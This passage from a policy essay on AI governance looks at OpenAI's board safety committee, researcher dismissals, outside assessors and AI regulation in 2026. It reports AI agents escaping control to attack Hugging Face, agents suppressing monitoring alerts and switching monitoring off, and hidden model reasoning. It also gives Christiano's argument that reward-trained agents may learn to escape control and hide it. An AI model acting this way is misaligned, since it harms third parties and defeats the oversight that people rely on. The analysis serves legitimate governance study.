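
The attack on Hugging Face also showed a limit on what any committee could have done. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. If so, even candid managers could not have warned the committee in time. The state also alleges that OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. No court has tested either claim.

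Board oversight of safety may become harder. The Associated Press reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI said in early October that it had found agents in use inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The board's Safety and Security Committee depends on managers for information, and managers depend on monitoring systems. If agents can interfere with those systems, managers may unknowingly tell the committee that there are no problems when there are.

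The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, which comes too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, and no customer was using them. The directors may well have the authority to stop a training run too, since the framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level and the OpenAI Foundation says that the committee governs safety practices throughout the company. But a release comes with a date, a test report and a request for approval, whereas a training run can become dangerous when no committee is meeting. Directors can deal with this only by deciding in advance which events must stop a run automatically and when managers must contact the board.

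### Why Paul Christiano joined

On 9 September, a few days after Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, would join its board and the SSC. He would also attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano ran OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method for training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He later worked on testing frontier models for the US government.

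In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he joined because there was now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano argues that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, perhaps in several months to several years. OpenAI has predicted that this might happen within 18 months. Better AI researchers would then build still better ones, and six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. He also argues that companies train agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to escape human control and hide what they have done. He thought the recent incidents showed that this was no longer only theoretical.

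He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. A constant 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply a risk of around 6% in each of the two later years.

Christiano wrote that joining OpenAI's board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, although the headline of Raj's article, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, makes him sound like a critic of OpenAI in particular. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and publishing evidence. He also thought companies could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level without national and international coordination.

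One could object that someone who believes this should vote to stop development rather than help supervise it. Christiano could answer, consistent with his view, that if OpenAI stopped alone, its competitors would carry on and the world would lose whatever good influence OpenAI might have had. But the same reasoning could justify approving almost any model, so it would help outsiders if he said beforehand what evidence would make him vote no.

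Christiano plainly has two of the four qualities that Hambrick and his co-authors look for in a monitor, expertise and motivation. He has not worked for OpenAI since 2021, which helps his independence, though the employees he oversees may include former colleagues. The greatest uncertainty is whether he will have enough time, because he is keeping his post as a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses his expertise in testing other companies' models too.

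Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment proves little until the committee does something outsiders can see.

California has already used his frankness against OpenAI. The complaint it filed in November quoted his sentence about loss of control almost in full and attributed it to current and former employees. Lawyers will conclude that directors who worry in public can strengthen a lawsuit against their own company. If other directors keep quiet as a result, outsiders will learn even less about what boards think.

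### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers from its safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

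Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records of the attack. He says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and he points out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking any. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

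OpenAI says all three fired researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it acted after "a thorough investigation". The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

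The researchers suspect another motive. They had been pressing companies across the industry to commit to keeping models' reasoning readable, the issue that Astra had made urgent. In their joint letter, they argued that companies should not pursue developments that make models harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring. Understanding AI reports that the researchers also knew of rumours inside the company that they had tipped off The Information, a news site that had written about Astra's hidden reasoning. The researchers denied tipping off the site.

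The two sides disagree less about what happened than about why OpenAI acted. Wang accepts that she opened the email, and the other two accept that they talked to outsiders a great deal. The open questions are whether this broke the rules and whether OpenAI would have dismissed them for it if they had caused it less trouble. OpenAI may have fair reasons for withholding the details, including the privacy of the people involved. But its explanation, like the old board's charge against Altman in 2023, alleges a breach of trust without giving particulars, and outsiders have no better reason to accept it on faith.

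Other employees have to act without knowing the answer. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would also deny it, so the denial cannot reassure anyone. This weakens board oversight even if OpenAI's account is true. Besides senior managers, the SSC's only regular source of information is the safety teams, whose members now have to wonder whether they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly.

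The SSC is well placed to repair some of this damage. It could require managers to get its consent before dismissing anyone who works on safety, or ask an outside lawyer to review these three cases and publish the findings. A review would help only if the lawyer could publish specific conclusions about each case, since the few paragraphs summarizing the WilmerHale review settled little.

### Outside assessors

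Altman promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would work inside the company.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do. Apollo will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn by earning rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also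 publish its findings. "Based on what each evaluation needs", the assessors may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible.

Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reports that the pilot of OpenAI's new safety programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had spoken of. OpenAI's protocols cover the scope of each assessment, a secure room on its premises, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Most of these rules have an ordinary justification, since an outsider with a copy of an unreleased model would be a target for thieves. But they also give the company many chances to influence what the assessors look at and when the public learns what they found.

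The four also differ in their independence from OpenAI. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's, and Apollo's researchers co-wrote the 2025 paper on covert rule-breaking with OpenAI staff. METR may be the most valuable to the directors because it will examine training, during which agents have already got out of control. But it will do so just after OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact, who says he was fired over his dealings with METR.

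The programme would help OpenAI's directors most if the assessors reported to the SSC before publication and the committee, rather than the company, decided what they examined next.

### How other developers compare

OpenAI's arrangements are unusual mainly for their detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 companies. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

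The criteria fall under four headings. The governance heading covers board-level oversight, decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The "best practice" column below shows what a company would score if it copied the highest-scoring competitor on each criterion.

| Heading | Median score | Best practice among the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, including board oversight | 20% | 75% |
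| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because banks and airlines worked out long ago how to make someone independent responsible for risk, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers of AI. A low score on analysis may therefore reflect immature science, but a low score on governance is harder to excuse because a company could raise it by copying existing arrangements.

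Stelling and colleagues gave the 12 companies a median score of 0% for having a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three others, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, scored above zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, which Schuett proposed as an obvious first step. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision or have a veto.

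These scores measure companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has written down, and that scoring involves judgement. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company with a well-drafted policy and a passive board could score well. Even so, outsiders need a written commitment before they can accuse a company of breaking it.

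Among OpenAI's main competitors, Anthropic gave its directors the most clearly defined role. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, the chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. If they decided to proceed, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors did not have to approve releases, so they had less power than OpenAI says its committee has. But the board did have to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust.

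The frameworks that Google, Meta and xAI published in 2025 left such decisions to managers. Google's referred to internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, Meta's gave the choice to a leadership team, and xAI's described assigning "risk owners" to particular dangers. In companies whose founders or parent control most of the votes, even a board committee might make little difference, because those owners can replace its members.

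In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The existing rules required the board to approve changes, so Anthropic's directors, some of them chosen by the trust, presumably voted for this one.

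They may have had good reasons. A careful company that stops alone could hand the lead to a careless one, and a pledge its makers would not keep does little good. But Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to lower their standards together. If every leading developer adopted Anthropic's condition and none was far ahead, none would have to pause.

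## What can outside regulation do that a board cannot?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, reasoning that a company that stopped alone would fall behind. Its directors could not have solved that problem, because a board has authority only over its own company. A public regulator can make and enforce rules that bind every competitor in a country at once. It can also protect people who own no shares in any of the companies, and punish a company whose directors ignored the risks.

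### Why one careful company is not enough

Suppose two companies each have a new model ready and each must choose between releasing it now and waiting for more safety tests. The illustrative scores below show how well each company does by its own standards.

| | The rival waits | The rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | 6 each | 2 for the company, 8 for the rival |
| The company releases | 8 for the company, 2 for the rival | 3 each |

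Suppose two rival companies each choose whether to release or wait. If the rival waits, a company earns 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If the rival releases, it earns 3 by releasing and 2 by waiting. Each company earns more by releasing whatever its rival does, so both release and earn 3, although both would have earned 6 if both had waited. A careful board at one company cannot solve this by insisting on waiting, because its company would then earn 2 and the rival would earn 8.

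Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 3 on any company that releases before the tests are finished. Releasing then earns 5 if the rival waits and 0 if it doesn't, while waiting still earns 6 and 2. Waiting is the better choice in both cases, so both companies wait and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would work if companies that released early were certain to pay it. If they expect to pay only one time in three, it has to be above 6.

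Both companies are better off under the rule, since each earns 6 instead of 3. A chief executive who asks for regulation but keeps racing until it arrives is therefore not contradicting himself, though critics often call this hypocrisy. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, sees this pattern throughout the industry. He quotes Anthropic's explanation that it made no sense to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead", and notes that OpenAI cut its testing time under the same pressure.

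In principle, companies could manage this without a law. If the same two rivals face the choice every few months, each can promise to wait as long as the other does. A company that breaks the promise gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round, so it does better by keeping the promise if it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. But later losses won't deter a company that expects this year's winner to stay ahead permanently. Companies also can't easily see what their rivals are doing, and the promise may count as collusion under competition law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

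Regulation is harder than the game suggests. In the game, both companies do better when both wait, but if the models are already safe, the penalty only delays useful products. A regulator also has to know which tests are worth waiting for, which is much harder than setting a fine. The scores count only the outcomes for the two companies, not for anyone else.

### Harm to people outside the company

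The people a company might harm usually have no influence over its decisions. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents in July 2026, and it discovered the attack before OpenAI did. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, states, "The public should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves".

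Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware who spent much of his career judging directors, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that companies have been leaving such costs to the public for a century. His examples of profitable new products that did great harm include tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol, opioids, and PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

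Strine blames part of this on the theory that shareholders get only what is left after a company has met everyone else's claims, which many scholars use to justify running companies for their shareholders. He calls the theory "nonsense" because companies regularly pay out profits, often long before anyone discovers the damage. Suppose a company pays its shareholders $10 billion over ten years, and in the eleventh year its product turns out to have done $15 billion of harm. If the company has only $3 billion left, the victims share that and the shareholders keep their $10 billion.

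He compares business to a football match in which a weak referee doesn't call fouls, and by the second half even the cleanest players are fouling to survive. In the game above, a company that would prefer to wait likewise releases because its rival will.

Strine chose products that turned out badly, so his list can't tell us how often new technologies do. His history is good evidence that companies won't restrain themselves, but it is also evidence that governments can take decades to step in. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the country did not finally ban it for road vehicles until 1996. A response that slow would come too late for a harm that nobody can undo.

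He would therefore rely on liability as well as rules. He leans towards initially making companies that use AI pay for the harm it causes, even if the victim cannot prove carelessness. Once there are sound methods for showing that a system is safe, companies could defend themselves by showing this. He thinks a company's ignorance of how its AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense". If a subsidiary can't pay, liability should pass up the chain of owners until it reaches one that can.

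This would give directors a strong reason to ask questions about common harms, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of an accident that would do $2 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion. Thomas makes the same point about AI developers, and he doubts that insurers would fill the gap. The private insurers of American nuclear plants offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and the government provides further cover above that.

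### Tallarita's case for public control

Strine mainly objects that companies make others bear the consequences of their mistakes. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, doubts that a company could stop the worst mistakes even if it wanted to. Two weeks after Altman's return, he drew this lesson from OpenAI's crisis in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023).

Matteo Gatti sets out the reasoning in his review of the article for the legal site Jotwell. The people who designed OpenAI's structure had little incentive to close every loophole in its limits on profit, because they had made large investments. Even limits without loopholes would have failed, because another company could hire the staff and use their knowledge without those limits, as Microsoft nearly did. If one company bound itself completely, investors would prefer competitors with vaguer commitments.

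Finally, Tallarita argues that a board's right to switch off an AI system may be worth nothing if the system is out of control. Nobody can write a contract that covers every future event, so company law gives somebody, usually the board, the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. That right is valuable only while people can still control the thing it covers. Tallarita therefore recommends "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. Board Agenda, a governance magazine, quotes his conclusion that clever company structures "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

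The argument about capital has held up well. OpenAI has since dropped its cap on profits to raise more money. Anthropic's stockholders can change the terms of the trust above its board, and Tallarita expected investors to like that kind of vagueness.

The argument about control is weaker as a case for government, since an official can't switch off an escaped system either. It shows that precautions have to come before the danger, during training and testing, and a board could order those too. Government's only advantage here is that it can order them everywhere. The comparison with nuclear weapons also depends on having something to count. Inspectors can track uranium because it is scarce and physical. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chips used to train the largest models, and Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts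 that officials can see these much more easily than software.

Gatti adds that private arrangements tend to neglect the public partly because lawyers write a company's charter for the clients who pay them, and society isn't one of them. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring supports his argument. Its directors must consider only the mission on safety matters because two attorneys general were in a position to demand that rule.

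### What regulators lack

The former directors asked first for disclosure and incident tracking, which suggests that they knew how little officials could see. Regulators have even less access to information about a company than its directors do. Thomas points out that the most important facts about a model are either trade secrets or in the heads of the people who built it. He adds that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit anyone who could interpret them. Ball is less worried about recruitment, because the British and American AI safety institutes found capable staff. He worries more about funding. The US agency that enforces export limits on AI chips has bipartisan support but old computer systems and too small a budget.

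A regulator can learn some things that a board can't. It can compare what several companies say about the same danger, while each board hears from its own company's management. It can also make false answers a legal offence. But a company may still not answer a regulator's questions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, four months after the Hugging Face attack, the attorney general's office said OpenAI still had not answered its "detailed questions".

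Laws on AI also become outdated quickly. Many apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball observes that such thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. He adds that a fixed threshold will eventually cover small firms as computing gets cheaper. He would regulate companies rather than individual models, and his rules would also cover models that companies use only internally.

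California's experience supports him. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face attack, which happened less than a year after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. This is probably because the law makes a loss of control reportable mainly when it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the narrower approach a mistake.

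Ball and Strine both fear that special interests will capture the regulator, but they disagree about which ones. Strine expects AI companies to buy weak rules, and he would ban corporate political spending unless a large majority of stockholders had approved a plan for it. Ball thinks AI companies can shape the rules without corruption, because officials defer to people who know more. But he worries at least as much about doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who could use a central regulator to slow down a technology that threatens their income.

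Governments also have their own interests. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, so dependence on an industry doesn't always make a regulator timid. Ties between AI companies and the experts who advise on regulation are harder to avoid. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, has 13 authors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was a trustee of Anthropic's trust in January. He may well be among the best-qualified people in the country to advise on the law, but relying on experts with such ties is how small fields come to regulate themselves without anyone intending it.

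The game shows why foreign competitors matter. Suppose the rival is in another country, where the penalty doesn't apply. It releases because that still earns it more. The company at home earns 2 by waiting and 0 by releasing and paying the penalty, so it waits. Without the rule, both would have released and earned 3. The rule therefore lowers the home company's payoff by 1 point and gives its foreign rival 5.

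Whether the rule is still worth having depends on the danger. If each release adds its own risk, for example because each company's agents might escape, one release is better than two. But if the first release anywhere does the harm, as when a model shows everyone how to make a weapon, the home company's restraint protects hardly anyone. Strine accepts that no country can stop AI alone, and compares the problem to limiting nuclear weapons. He hopes the European Union's law will lead other countries to adopt stricter rules, since large companies want to sell in Europe and will have to meet its standards there.

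OpenAI's leaders also object that holding models back has dangers of its own. The Los Angeles Times quotes Altman and Pachocki as writing that the safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed", so that more people can help society adapt. They compared this to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, rather than stopping people from driving. Toner and McCauley cited seat belts too, in arguing for regulation. Altman and Pachocki are right that cars became safer without being banned, but drivers and carmakers did not widely adopt seat belts until governments required them.

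### Private regulators under public supervision

Two proposals try to keep the binding force of law while leaving the technical work to people closer to the industry.

Under Ball's plan, the government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, and developers could choose whether to join one. The body would check that its members met a high standard of care. In return, members could not be sued when their customers misused their models, for example to commit fraud. Several bodies would compete on price, methods and technical standards. Ball asks why people who distrust other monopolies accept one in regulation. He also thinks private bodies would adopt new technology faster than government agencies, and that companies would trust private bodies with commercial secrets.

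The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body. The safeguard in such schemes, according to Thomas, is that every member loses its protection if one member's failure leads the government to withdraw the body's licence. Careful companies therefore have reason to avoid lax bodies and careless partners. He doubts this would work for a specialist body with only a few members, because there would be little peer pressure.

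The reward in Ball's plan also doesn't match the danger. The plan protects companies from lawsuits over what their customers do, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them itself. In the game, this protection is a bonus for waiting, and it has to be worth more than 2 to change a company's choice. It might be worth that much for everyday fraud claims, but a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt anyway gains little from protection against damages it could never pay. Strine would instead make lawsuits easier to win, at least until companies can prove their systems are safe.

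Thomas proposes a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Every brokerage firm must join FINRA, and members' fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. It can fine brokers or ban them for life. A majority of its directors must come from outside the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

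For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join the industry's body. Thomas suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association to which every major American developer except xAI belonged in April 2026. Each member would have a seat on the body's board alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Company staff would help write the testing rules. Small changes, such as an updated test, would take effect at once, and the agency could reverse them afterwards. Larger changes would take a few months.

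In his example, a model scores above a set limit on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The rules then require its developer to run more tests and submit the results before release. If the developer releases the model without doing so, the body can suspend the model and fine the company. If the body does nothing, the agency can go to court itself.

This fits the game better than Ball's plan does, because no company can opt out. It also lets competitors legally agree on safety standards. Its weakness is that it might have few members. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms and does not depend on any one of them. A body for frontier AI might have a dozen members, all rich and politically powerful, and all with seats on the board that writes its rules. Thomas admits that this concentrates power and would require strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers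 and an agency willing to intervene. He argues that having few members also makes cheating harder to hide.

FINRA's own record is mixed. Bernie Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, was a broker supervised by self-regulatory organisations for decades. His victims had account statements and could try to withdraw their money, and the fraud collapsed when they did. People at risk from an untested model would have nothing similar to check. The nuclear industry may be a closer precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies set up their own body to inspect one another, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its inspectors and its power to shut down plants.

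### What the rules require now

The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest rules now in force. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office checks compliance and can demand documents or test a model itself. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

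A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each new model, and must usually bring in outside evaluators. They must also make someone responsible for overseeing these risks (the code suggests a board committee) and someone else responsible for checking that the controls work, such as an internal audit team. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

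The Act has one large gap. It mostly exempts research and testing a company does before putting a model on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send that office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is unlikely to change a decision about a major release. Under the EU's rules, a developer with $20 billion of annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

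SB 53's rules on internal reporting could help directors more than any other part of the law, but they have received little attention. Large developers must let staff report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't have to receive it. The rules make directors less dependent on a colleague like Sutskever coming forward, although they cover only concerns about catastrophic danger and violations of SB 53.

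California has also started to regulate the auditors. Crowell & Moring reported in October 2026 that new state laws created a process to validate AI auditors. Two bills dealt with the subject. As Thomas described SB 813 in April, when it was still before the legislature, a state commission would set standards and license independent organisations to verify AI developers. Developers that chose to be verified and passed would gain some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, as first written, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report misconduct by auditors. Bills like these could only partly answer Toner's complaint that invited auditors are at the mercy of the company, since a licence doesn't oblige any developer to let the auditor in.

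**New York and Illinois.** *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, compares these states' laws with California's and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 has the strongest checks of the three because it will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

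On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a one-page agreement. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and use; an internal team that checks whether the controls work; an independent outside auditor; and an independent board committee that oversees both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It does not name the auditors or specify what they must test.

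Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring the auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards.

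The accord's board committee changes little for OpenAI, which already has one. It is a bigger change for Google, Meta and xAI, although Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace any director who opposes him.

**Proposals in Congress.** The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but since June 2026 it has had a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require independent audits and incident reports from developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that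 poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so unlike the EU's Act, it could apply to the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face.

| Rule | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Nobody, under this law |
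| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody, under this law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 | No approval needed before release |
| White House accord | Auditor the company hires; board committee | Only the company |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Independent auditors | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreements | Two attorneys general | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |

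On paper, OpenAI's board committee has more power over a release than any American regulator has under the new AI safety laws. Public officials can mostly learn what a company did and punish it for breaking its commitments. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would only partly change this, because an official would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. A board can act on much weaker evidence, such as a suspicion that the tests were too easy, and order more of them without proving anything to a judge.

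### Enforcement to December 2026

California's action against OpenAI shows how long enforcement takes. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August, and *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the subpoena at the end of September. He sued on 16 November. In the meantime, OpenAI released Astra, its most capable model, without needing the state's permission.

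The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. If he wins, the penalty could far exceed what SB 53 allows. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that the state cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it knew of the danger.

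The suit also alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety are deceptive. This gives voluntary commitments, including the accord, more force than they seem to have, because a company that breaks a public promise may be misleading its customers. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer promises. A law that specifies what companies must publish, as SB 53 does, makes it harder for them to be vague.

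At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in September that it was investigating the leading developers, but it has not announced a result. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has to promote the industry as well as police it, because he is also one of four officials who lead Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. The force is to keep America ahead in AI and report on the technology's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

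For a year, the administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, a White House plan for a light national standard, and a proposed FTC statement that federal rules override some state ones. None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws without a statute. But the pressure may have had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

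The industry's case for a single national rule deserves more weight than its critics usually give it. Complying with fifty sets of rules costs a small company much more, relative to its size, than a large one, and Toner and McCauley raised the same worry about regulatory moats. The trade group CCIA says that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. But for the few companies that train frontier models, following three similar state laws costs little compared with the models themselves.

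The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build more advanced ones, which is the danger that worries Christiano most.

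Obernolte's support matters because any bill will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and the accord Trump signed says only that its commitments might become law "over time". The length of any ban on state laws will be part of the bargaining. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objecting to a proposed three-year ban: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."
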